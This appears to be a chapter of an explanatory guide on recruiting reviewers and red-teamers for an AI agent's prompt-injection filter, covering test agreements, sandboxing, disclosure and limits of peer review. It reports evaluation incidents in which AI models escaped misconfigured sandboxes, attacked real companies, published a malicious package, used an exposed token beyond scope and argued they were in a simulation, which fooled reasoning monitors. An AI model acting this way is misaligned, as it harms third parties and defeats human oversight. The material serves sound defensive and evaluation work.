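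The filter's developer would face the same flood if she offered a bounty. Suppose people submit 200 texts that they say beat the filter. Many might resemble curl's ordinary bugs, in that the filter lets them through but no agent would obey them. At 20 minutes each, checking them all by hand would take her about 67 hours. She could avoid most of this work by publishing a program that sends a text through the filter to a test agent and records whether the agent takes a forbidden action. People could then check their own attacks before submitting them, and she would read only those that worked.

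She should also run AI tools against the filter herself before asking anyone for help, so that a volunteer with three hours doesn't spend them on flaws a machine could have found overnight.

### Whom to choose

A developer who can get only three reviewers should choose quite different people. One should expect the claim to fail, such as a researcher who has argued that filters of this kind don't work. He will look hardest for the flaw, and his opinion will carry more weight if he doesn't find one. Another should have regular practice attacking agents, because suspecting that a filter is weak is much easier than breaking it. The third should come from the intended readership, perhaps an office administrator who would decide whether to install the filter.

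The administrator is the easiest reviewer to forget. In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it’s reception*, an anonymous non-technical writer describes what went wrong when they and an anonymous technical co-author published a critique of Conjecture, a venture-funded AI safety company. The pair had shown the draft to reviewers, especially people they expected to disagree, hoping to address objections early. The reviewers gave useful feedback, but the readers who objected after publication were quite different people who lacked the reviewers' background knowledge. The writers had also left out basic context, such as why they were writing the series.

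After an earlier critique, they decided to show each draft to five to ten experts, including some likely to agree and some likely to disagree. For the next round, they planned to recruit "typical" readers. They found it hard to get technical people to do unpaid, anonymous work that might attract a lot of hostility.

This is one case, and the writers had an interest in blaming missing context. At least one reader found the critique too judgemental and personal, and an expert reviewer could also have told them that. Still, experts have trouble noticing what an outsider will misread. A security researcher knows that "blocked 990 of 1,000 attack texts" doesn't make a mailbox safe, but an administrator may not. The developer could ask the administrator to read her summary for five minutes, put it away and list what he would now let an agent do. If he mentions the payroll account, the summary needs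 rewriting, even if every number is correct.

Reviewers should also differ in their methods. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. AISLE, a company that sells a rival tool, then submitted 29 findings. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that six became CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. By October, AISLE (2026) was reporting 28 valid findings and 24 CVEs.

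Fort is a co-founder of AISLE, so the company had a strong interest in telling this story. But Stenberg separately credits AISLE with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person has found. For the filter's developer, the story suggests that a second reviewer who uses the same tool or knows the same tricks as the first adds less than one who works differently.

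### A model request

The developer's request has to let a busy stranger decide quickly whether to help. Hers might read:

> Could you spend about three hours, by 4 December, trying to break an email filter before I publish it? I'm asking you because you have broken similar filters. Mine blocks planted instructions in what an AI agent's tools return. Version 0.3 blocked 990 of the 1,000 attack texts in one public benchmark (March 2026 release). It also blocked 40 of 2,000 harmless emails. The attacker I have in mind has read the filter's code and can send the user any number of emails, but can't change the agent or its settings. He wants the agent to send a private file to an outside address. The benchmark did not test an attacker this strong, which is why I need you. I'm most likely to be wrong in three places. I wrote some of the rules after reading attacks from this benchmark, so the 990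 may overstate how well the filter works. I worked mainly from English examples, and other languages or invisible characters may get through. All the harmless emails came from one office, so other users may see many more false alarms. I will give you the code and rules, my logs, and a test agent with a fake mailbox, which installs with one command and includes a script that shows whether your attack worked. Please attack only this copy. If you have only ten minutes, I'd like to know which sentence here you believe least. I can't pay you, but I will name you and state exactly what you tested, or leave you out if you prefer, and you will see that wording before I publish. If you find a kind of attack that usually works, I will either fix the filter and test it again on new attacks or report the weakness beside the 990. If I can do neither by 14 December, I will postpone publication.

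A real request would name the benchmark and link to the files. The threat model is deliberately harder than the one behind the 990, because repeating the benchmark would waste an attacker's three hours. She also gives him the rules so that he doesn't spend much of his time working them out.

If a researcher lists her three doubts in the request, the reviewer knows where to start. The list also makes criticism less awkward, because he can confirm something she already suspects instead of delivering bad news. It could narrow his search too much, though, so she might send one reviewer the request without the list and see what he finds.

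A reviewer has little reason to begin if he suspects that the practitioner will publish the same sentence whatever he finds. She therefore has to promise what she will do if her claim fails, and she has to make that promise before she sees the results, when she doesn't yet know what keeping it will require.

She should tailor the request to each reader. The administrator needs the draft summary and perhaps 20 minutes, not the code. The sceptic may want the test design before he decides whether an attack is worth his time. arXiv tells authors not to email large numbers of possible endorsers at once, and the same restraint makes sense here, especially now that a language model can write 100 flattering requests in a minute. A short message that mentions something the recipient has done shows that the sender spent some time on it.

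If nobody answers, one reminder is reasonable. After that, she could offer to attack another developer's tool in return, as another forum user offered the writer whose $1,000 went unclaimed. An exchange costs no money, and each developer gets a reviewer who knows how much work it takes to build such a tool. Each also has a reason to go easy on the other, so neither should be the other's only reviewer.

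## What should be agreed before testing starts?

Before testing starts, the developer and the tester should write down what the tester may attack and what each will do if something goes wrong. A one-page email is enough for a small developer and a volunteer. A company that hires a testing firm will want a contract covering much the same points. A column in SC Media lists most of these points as things security teams already know how to handle.

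### Terms for a small test

The developer should first give the reviewer written permission, because breaking into a computer system without it is a crime in many countries. She can write that the reviewer may attack version 0.3 of her filter between two dates. She can't permit attacks on anything that belongs to someone else. Her test agent probably calls a model on another company's servers, and that company may have rules about what people send it. She should read those rules before inviting anyone to send it hundreds of attacks.

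The developer and reviewer should next agree on targets and exclusions. The reviewer may attack his copy of the filter, the test agent and its fake mailbox, but not the model company's servers or anyone who already uses an early version. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends agreeing on minimum coverage in advance and reporting any type of threat that nobody tested. If the reviewer spends all three hours on invisible characters, the developer has to tell her readers that he didn't try other languages.

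She should create the accounts the agent uses, fill the mailbox with invented mail, and close the accounts afterwards. A copy of her own mailbox would be more realistic, but the people who wrote to her never agreed to that. If the reviewer comes across real data anyway, he should stop, keep no copy and tell her.

The stop conditions define when a run must end, for instance when the agent contacts anything outside the test, when real data appears, or when the bill for the model passes a set amount. If the reviewer leaves attacks running unattended overnight, a program has to enforce these conditions.

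Network isolation matters more for agents than for most software, because a successful attack makes the agent do something harmful. The agent should be able to reach only the model. A fake mail server can accept a stolen file, record where it was going and never deliver it.

The logs should record each attack, the filter's decision, the agent's actions, the software versions and the network settings. Both parties need to agree on how long to keep the logs. The developer will want them for as long as readers may question her numbers, but they also contain working attacks, so she shouldn't leave copies unsecured.

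The reviewer and developer should agree that the reviewer will tell the developer about any working attack before telling anyone else, perhaps within a day. They should also agree on a date after which the reviewer may speak publicly, and on who may publish or redact what.

Finally, each side should promise to tell the other if it later finds a fault in the test setup. This term is easy to forget because both sides assume the setup works.

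### How simulated attacks reached real companies

A faulty test setup can harm people who never agreed to take part. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins at three real organisations.

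All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on an invented network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a firm that builds test environments for AI companies, supplied the environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

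In four of the runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the last run, Claude couldn't reach its assigned target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

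Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest break-ins dated from April.

The count of three incidents was also too low. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

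Other Irregular customers had the same problem. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose name matched that of an invented target (OpenAI, 2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model had also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular.

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all these disclosures refer to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, not to materially separate incidents. Its co-founder Omer Nevo explained in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that Irregular's engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real domain, and that models targeted that domain in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

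This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents came from a different scenario and only one involved a company's name. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of them, while a better choice of name would have prevented only that one. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also complained that an outsider could not check anything in Irregular's post, which gave no dates or total.

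Irregular told Calcalist that it sometimes leaves internet access on deliberately, because real attackers have it. That is reasonable, but the customer has to know. If the agreement for each evaluation had stated whether internet access was on, Anthropic and Irregular might have discovered that they disagreed. Someone could then have checked by trying to load an outside page from inside the environment.

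Reading the logs afterwards is a poor substitute for agreement before testing, because a sample can easily miss rare bad runs. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. If it had picked 1% of the 141,006 runs at random, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been slightly less than even.

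### Why the agent's own judgement is not a safeguard

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, which had been told that nothing was real. By September it had changed its mind, and it now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package, from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

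A stop condition should depend on what the agent does, such as opening a connection to an unknown address, not on its explanation, which can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably.

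Written limits still help. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An agent also needs a way to abort its task. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to do so.

A separate case at the UK AI Security Institute shows that a gap in the rules can cause trouble even when everyone knows the agents have internet access. The institute had given them access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. The institute later identified 19 events outside the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Among other things, that model had used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed and registered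 accounts with outside services. Staff noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, reports that its initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. This is mildly reassuring, though Anthropic's initial scan missed an incident.

### Checking the setup before the attacks begin

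Anthropic has since resumed outside cyber evaluations with new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it asks of everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- By default the test runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The keys for using the model stay outside the sandbox, and the tester verifies all this before every evaluation.
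- The model first tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way in.
- The prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network as instructions.
- A monitor that knows the limits watches each run, and ends it and alerts a person if the model crosses them.

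The agreement should cover the wording of the prompt, which is easy to overlook. The statement "You do not have internet access" is false if the network is misconfigured, and a model relying on it may mistake real systems for simulated ones. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies whether or not the network is configured correctly.

The filter's developer doesn't need all of this for a fake mailbox, but she can copy the main ideas. She should try to load an outside page from inside the test agent and confirm that it fails. For the attacker's address, she can use a domain ending in ".example" or ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. If she worries that a model might recognise such an ending and behave differently, she can use an ordinary-looking name, provided that the network is closed.

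A broken setup can also make the filter look better than it is. If the agent's email tool doesn't work, no attack will get a file out, and the filter will seem to have stopped them all. Before the reviewer starts, the developer should therefore check that a simple attack succeeds with the filter off, and that the filter, once on, blocks the same attack and lets an ordinary email through. OWASP AI Exchange explains that unless a control has worked under normal conditions, nobody can tell whether an attack defeated it or it was broken all along.

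A sealed test loses some realism. Anthropic still allows internet access when both it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. The developer needs such an exception less, because she can put poisoned web pages and emails inside the sandbox.

### A duty to report faults found later

Suppose a testing firm discovers in December that its environment was faulty in September. According to the SC Media column, most contracts require the firm to notify a customer only if something went wrong in that customer's own test, such as exposure of the customer's data or passwords. The column argues for three additions to these contracts.

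The firm would give the customer a dated record of every run, listing the version of the environment, the actual network access, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the environment, and where the firm keeps the evidence. It would have to tell the customer about any material fault in a configuration used in the customer's runs, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. The customer could also ask the firm to check past runs against the faulty configuration and report back.

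Such a notice should identify the affected runs and dates, the control that failed and any outbound traffic, and say which evidence the firm has examined and which is missing. Irregular's critics asked for much of the same information. When The Record asked Irregular whether the flaw had affected any clients beyond those already known, a spokesperson declined to give details because the investigation was still open. A client with these contract terms would have been entitled to a notice from Irregular without relying on a journalist to ask.

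Anthropic's search shows how much work good records could save. To be confident that it had found everything, Anthropic widened its review from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. But a record is useful only if someone measured the information in it. If Anthropic and Irregular had copied the intended settings into each record, all the bad runs might have been wrongly labelled "no internet access".

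The proposal comes from an opinion column, which cites no existing contract with these terms. The testing firm would also decide which faults were "material", and a firm that fears lawsuits may decide slowly. Even so, the duty seems worth having, because the customer usually has no other way to learn of the fault.

The filter's developer also owes her volunteers notice of any mistake that affects their tests. Suppose she finds that for two days in November the download contained version 0.2 of the filter instead of 0.3. Anyone who tested that download attacked the wrong version, and she can't tell them unless she kept a list of who downloaded which version. If she has already written that three people failed to break version 0.3, she must correct that too.

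### Who should hear about a flaw in an agent?

Coordinated disclosure works best when one organisation owns the flaw and can repair it, as Microsoft could with EchoLeak. Flaws in agents often involve several organisations. For example, the reviewer might find a way of phrasing instructions that gets them past the filter and makes agents from four companies obey them. The filter's developer can add a rule against that phrasing, but a reworded version may get through. The companies that make the models can train them to resist it, though not perfectly. The companies that build agents on those models can restrict the agents' permissions, but users then lose some functionality. All of these companies can reduce the harm, but each can reasonably say that the flaw is someone else's responsibility.

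Researchers had complained about the lack of rules for disclosing AI flaws well before 2026. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that in his earlier work testing ordinary software there were rules about whom to tell and when, but that his process for AI was as ad hoc as writing a paper and putting it on arXiv. If a flaw was in a model that other companies reached over the internet, it affected every product built on that model, and he didn't know whom to tell.

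The reviewer could first tell whoever can protect users soonest, here probably the filter's developer, and then the companies whose models and agents he has seen fail. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so he might give the exact wording only to those who can act on it. A complete repair may never come, so instead of waiting for one, he and the developer could agree on a date by which she will have warned users and suggested a way to limit the damage, such as requiring approval before the agent sends a file.

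### Flaw reports, disclosure programmes and safe harbour

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed borrowing three practices from software security. It described three obstacles: AI researchers had no habit of reporting flaws, there were few places to send reports, and outside testers had no legal protection.

They first recommend that testers submit a standard flaw report. The form should be quick to fill in and give the company enough detail to confirm the flaw, judge its urgency and reproduce it. The questions depend on, among other things, whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious attacker is involved. A useful report on the filter would contain the attack text, the versions and counts needed for any measured rate, and a list of the other products the reviewer tried.

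They also want AI companies to run disclosure programmes to receive such reports and coordinate the response to flaws that carry over between systems. Their remaining recommendation is a safe harbour, a company's promise to protect people who test its systems in good faith, for instance by not suing them or closing their accounts.

At the Stanford workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained that existing legal protections cover tests of software security but may not cover someone who tests a model for discrimination or toxic output. Testing a prompt-injection filter is probably closer to the protected work. Geiger also said that examples of research abandoned for fear of legal trouble would help the campaign, which suggests that campaigners didn't have many. Carlini, Geiger and several other speakers helped write the proposal, so the workshop isn't independent support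 for it.

Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic has a public form for reporting security flaws and, according to its page on voluntary commitments, several channels for outsiders to report flaws and other safety issues. But Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws in the company's own systems. Its examples are mostly conventional weaknesses in websites and servers, and it tells people to follow other owners' rules when testing systems that other companies run. This is a sensible limit on what Anthropic permits, but a reviewer whose attack works on four companies' agents still has to write several separate reports. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, stop conditions and notification with outside testers. That promise applies to people OpenAI has invited, not to strangers who find a flaw.

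Jonathan Spring of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency objected at the workshop that companies should handle AI flaws within the existing process for software flaws rather than a separate one. Longpre and colleagues borrow so much from that process that the disagreement may be small, but a separate form still gives a small team one more thing to monitor. A quick form could also attract bad reports like those that swamped curl, unless the recipient asks for an attack it can rerun.

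A more basic limit of safe harbour is that a company can make promises only on its own behalf. Anthropic had agreed to Irregular's tests, but the organisations that Claude broke into had not. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. Anthropic's promises could not settle those questions for the people affected.

The filter's developer could adopt a small version of all three customs in an afternoon. She needs an address for reports, a short list of what a report should include, and a promise not to take legal action against certain testers. The promise would cover anyone who attacks only their own copy, leaves other people's data alone and gives her 30 days before publishing. It wouldn't cover an attack on a stranger's mailbox, even one that her filter protects.

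## What can informal peer review establish?

Suppose the developer has recruited two of the people she wrote to, the researcher who doubts that filters like hers work and the tester who regularly attacks agents. Each has about three hours, which is enough time to find many problems in her draft report but far too little to show that the report is right.

### What reading can and can't find

With only the draft and the code, a careful reader might notice any of these faults:

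- The draft gives the number of tasks an agent "finished" but doesn't explain who decided that a task was finished.
- It has no baseline. If a list of twenty suspicious phrases would have blocked 970 of the same 1,000 texts, the filter's 990 is much less impressive.
- The benchmark contains no attack that splits an instruction across two emails, although the reader has seen that trick before.
- The confidence interval treats the 1,000 texts as separate attacks, when most are rewordings of a few templates.
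- The code examines only the first 5,000 characters of each email, so an attacker can put the instructions further down.

A reviewer can't confirm by reading that the results are real. If the developer copied the 990 from the wrong log, her table would look just as convincing. The reviewer also can't tell from the report alone whether the code works as described, and even if he reads the code, he can easily miss the line that makes the filter skip attachments. Rerunning the test would help catch both errors, but neither reading nor rerunning can rule out an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

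### How many planted errors reviewers catch

Medical journals have measured what reviewers miss by giving them papers with known errors. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and invited 420 reviewers to assess it. The 221 who sent reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed that average.

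In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over time. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training had only a slight effect. Individual reviewers differed a lot. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper.

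The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Every paper in the trial had nine major errors, so reviewers who gave a favourable verdict had usually missed most of them. A developer who receives one enthusiastic review and one hostile review should probably read the hostile one first.

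*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a survey of trials of such interventions, reports that *BMJ* reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript, with or without training, so they weren't especially hurried.

Adding reviewers helps, but less than one might hope. If each finds 29% of the major errors, as in the first *BMJ* paper, three reviewers working separately would find on average at most

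1 − (1 − 0.29)³ ≈ 64%

and fewer if some errors are hard for everyone.

These rates come from medical research papers, so they should not be quoted for security tools. The developer's volunteers have some advantages. She chose them because they know the problem, and she told them where she expects to be wrong. They can also run the filter and see at once whether an attack works. But the medical researchers put all their errors in the text, while a flaw in a filter may be visible only in the code, or only when someone sends it an unusual email. The trials still give her good reason not to assume that a competent reader will find most of the flaws.

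### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Suppose the sceptic finds eight flaws and the tester finds six, with four on both lists. Together they have found ten. A method called capture-recapture uses the overlap to estimate roughly how many flaws they both missed. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of the next catch is marked.

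Here the tester found four of the sceptic's eight flaws, or half. If he finds half of all flaws, his six are half of the total, which must be twelve:

(8 × 6) / 4 = 12

Since the reviewers have seen ten, two remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work separately and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, some flaws are much harder to find than others. Anyone who checks a total will notice that it doesn't add up, but every reviewer may miss a bug that appears only when an email mixes two alphabets.

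Suppose there are really 30 flaws. Each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of the ten easy ones, but only a 5% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds eight flaws, seven of them easy, and about five appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 13. Together the reviewers have found 11, so the estimate is again that two remain, when the true number is 19. Hard flaws rarely appear on either list and almost never on both, so the overlap gives almost no sign of them.

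The estimate is also unreliable because it is based on so few flaws. If the developer decides that one of the four shared flaws is really two different ones, the overlap falls to three, the estimated total rises from 12 to 16, and the estimated number unseen rises from two to five. The estimate can be too high as well, if one reviewer looks only at the statistics and the other only at the code.

So she can't tell readers that only two flaws remain. The method is more useful as a warning. If two people examined the same material and their lists of flaws hardly overlap, they have almost certainly missed some.

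An author could also plant a few flaws in the draft, after telling the reviewers she will. If a reviewer finds only one of four, he is probably missing many of the real flaws too. But planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and the author must remove them before publication.

### When two committees judge the same paper

Reviewers who notice the same fault can still disagree about whether it matters. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2021 the organisers sent 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers analysed, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Each committee rejected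 about half the papers the other accepted. A smaller experiment in 2014 had similar results, with disagreement on 43 of 166 papers.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses a statistical model of public scores, rather than an experiment, to estimate how often two committees at the ICLR conference would have disagreed. It estimates that they would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. When Huang checked the model against the 2021 NeurIPS results, excluding withdrawn papers, its main version predicted 21.9% disagreement, and the actual figure was 26.6%.

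NeurIPS committees choose papers for a limited number of places, so many of their disagreements are about how interesting or important a paper is. The 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if cases that a committee's own area chair had marked as borderline count as agreements. A volunteer who reviews a filter has no places to fill, so the NeurIPS results do not imply that half of all security reviews would come out differently with other reviewers.

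The committees' handling of definite faults is more relevant to a filter. The conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it considered a fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Both committees for each paper could also flag it for ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. This small overlap is more likely to mean that reviewers had different ideas of what to flag than that about 169 papers deserved a flag, as capture-recapture would suggest. The developer and her reviewers should agree on what counts as a flaw before comparing lists.

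She should also collect their comments before they talk to each other. Huang points out that conference reviewers see one another's opinions before settling their scores, which makes them seem to agree more than they would if they worked alone. For 24 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, two committees were each unanimous but disagreed with each other. Three volunteers who agree after a long discussion may therefore be giving her little more than one opinion.

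### Sabre, a defence that passed peer review

Even formal peer review can pass a security claim that is badly wrong. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security, accepted a paper for 2024 on Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as images, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake. Sabre cleans each input before it reaches the model. The paper reported that the best attacks on a standard set of images succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against earlier defences. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, changed one line of the published test code, and the attack success rate rose to 100%.

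Strong attacks on such models calculate which small change to the input will do the most damage. Sabre's test code replaced part of that calculation with a crude approximation. Researchers use this approximation when a defence makes the exact calculation impossible, but Sabre did not make it impossible, so the approximation only discarded information that the attack needed. When Carlini removed the approximation, the defended model's accuracy under attack on images of handwritten digits fell below 5%. It fell to zero when he ran the attack for 100 steps instead of seven.

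Referees could have seen from the Sabre paper alone that something was wrong. In one speech test, the model was more accurate under one of the attacks (95.68%) than on ordinary recordings (83.57%). The paper also reported about 93% accuracy against an attacker who could turn any image solid grey. Other faults showed up only in the code or in correspondence. For example, the paper claimed robustness to adaptive attacks, but its authors told Carlini that they had not designed any attack specifically for Sabre.

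Sabre's designers, Diallo and Patras, replied that cleaning also removes noise from ordinary inputs, and that attacks designed for Sabre were outside the paper's scope. Excluding those attacks doesn't help anyone who uses the defence, because attackers can still use them. Diallo and Patras accepted that the one-line change reduced accuracy under attack to zero, and they altered the defence. Carlini broke the next three versions too, the last by adding a minus sign. Most of this is his own account of a dispute, but he printed his changes to the code, so others can test them. One case can't show how often review fails this badly, though Carlini counts Sabre as the second such defence the conference had accepted in two years.

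### What artefact evaluation adds

Many computer science conferences now offer artefact evaluation, usually after they have accepted a paper. Evaluators can typically award three badges:

- "Available" means that the code and data are in a lasting public archive.
- "Functional" means that the artefact is complete and documented, and that it runs.
- "Reproduced" means that the evaluators ran it and obtained the paper's main results, within a reasonable margin.

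The developer could get something similar from one patient friend with a clean computer. He would download version 0.3, follow her instructions to install it, run the 1,000 texts through it and check whether he also counts 990. This would catch a number copied from the wrong log, a missing file or a setting that exists only on her machine. If the test includes an agent whose model runs on someone else's servers, his results will vary a little, and she should decide beforehand how much variation is acceptable.

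But rerunning a test also repeats its mistakes. Evaluators who ran Sabre's original code would probably have obtained impressive numbers, because the faulty line was part of the test. The fourth version would have given them a better chance of noticing a problem, because Carlini measured 100% accuracy under attack on it, while the paper reported 93%. The friend should therefore also change part of the test, for example by writing 20 new attacks and checking whether the filter still blocks nearly all of them.

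### EVMbench and its answer key

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong, and a faithful rerun will mark the results against the same wrong answers. EVMbench tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI released it with Paradigm and OtterSec on 18 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes how the makers had checked it, through quality control by Paradigm's experts, automated checks by AI agents, and attempts to cheat the grading program.

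Less than two weeks later, OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, published two objections. The first was contamination, since most of the flaws came from public audits of 2024 and 2025 and the models may have read the answers during training. The second was that at least four flaws listed as high-severity don't work. In one, an attacker supposedly cancels the same order twice and collects two refunds. OpenZeppelin replies that the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without one. An agent that correctly reported no flaw there would lose marks.

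All four disputed flaws come from code for Tempo, a payments blockchain. OpenZeppelin had examined only the audits too recent to be in the models' training data, so it can't say how many errors the rest of the benchmark contains. The firm sells audits and was developing its own AI tools, which gave it a reason to find fault with a rival's benchmark. But its arguments are about what particular lines of code do, so any experienced smart contract programmer can check them.

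OpenAI doesn't answer these objections in its announcement, but it does concede a different weakness, that the grader can't reliably tell whether an extra flaw reported by an agent is real. OpenAI also puts the number of flaws at 117, while OpenZeppelin counted 120, and doesn't explain the difference. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether the makers removed any of the disputed items.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release, to check for contamination. OpenAI had reported that its best agent completed 71% of the benchmark's exploit tasks. On the new incidents, agents failed in all 110 combinations of agent and incident. This doesn't prove that the old scores came from memory, because the new tasks were also harder. Agents had to fetch data from a copy of the blockchain, taken just before the real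 attack, and make a profit without hints. Agents found up to 65% of the flaws in the new incidents, compared with at most 47.5% on EVMbench's own tasks. This result gives no evidence that memory raised the detection scores, but the two sets of flaws differ too much for it to rule out contamination.

The filter's benchmark has an answer key too, because someone labelled each of the 1,000 texts an attack. A volunteer could read 50 of them and try them on an agent with the filter off. If five turn out to be harmless, the developer has been counting false alarms as successes.

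### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read 1,000 texts, which volunteers rarely have time to do. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried AI reviewers on its submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system cost under $1 per paper and wrote all the reviews in less than a day. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference staff generally found the AI reviews helpful and preferred them to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

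The survey was optional and measured opinions. An author who hasn't noticed an error in his own paper will not mark a review down for missing it. To learn how many errors the system catches, the organisers would need to run something like the medical trials, planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers find.

Peng and colleagues tested how well agents find flaws in code. Their best agent scored 47.5%, although that figure depends on EVMbench's disputed answer key. Agents reliably caught well-known kinds of flaw, but neither this test nor the original EVMbench penalised false alarms. A tool that reported 300 flaws, half of them false, could therefore score very well and still waste a week of a developer's time. The models in the study date from February 2026 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

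A model seems to help most when a person asks it a narrow question. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist and pictures of parts of the Sabre paper, and it correctly identified both impossible results. But he had already chosen where it should look, and his question implied that something there was wrong. Sabre's designers objected that such models make things up and shouldn't judge papers. Carlini had checked both answers himself, which deals with the objection in this case. But it also means the model didn't replace an expert.

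The developer could ask a model to look for numbers in her tables that contradict the text, or for steps in her method that the code doesn't implement. She should give it no access to email or other tools during this check, because her logs are full of prompt injections and it may follow one.

### How to describe the review fairly

Richard Smith, a co-author of the *BMJ* trial, describes peer review as "hard to define" in *Peer review* (Smith, 2006), which is mostly about journals. But most readers who see "peer-reviewed" on a filter's web page will think of a journal or conference that could have refused to publish, which the developer's volunteers could not do. Three hours of reading is also far too little to support the even stronger claim "independently validated".

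| Phrase | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| "Two people commented on a draft" | They read some of it and replied |
| "Peer-reviewed" | A journal or conference accepted the paper after referees had assessed it |
| "Results reproduced" | Someone else ran the maker's test and got her numbers |
| "Independently validated" | People outside her control tested the claim by methods they chose, and their results supported it |

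After correcting eight of the ten flaws, the developer could write in her report:

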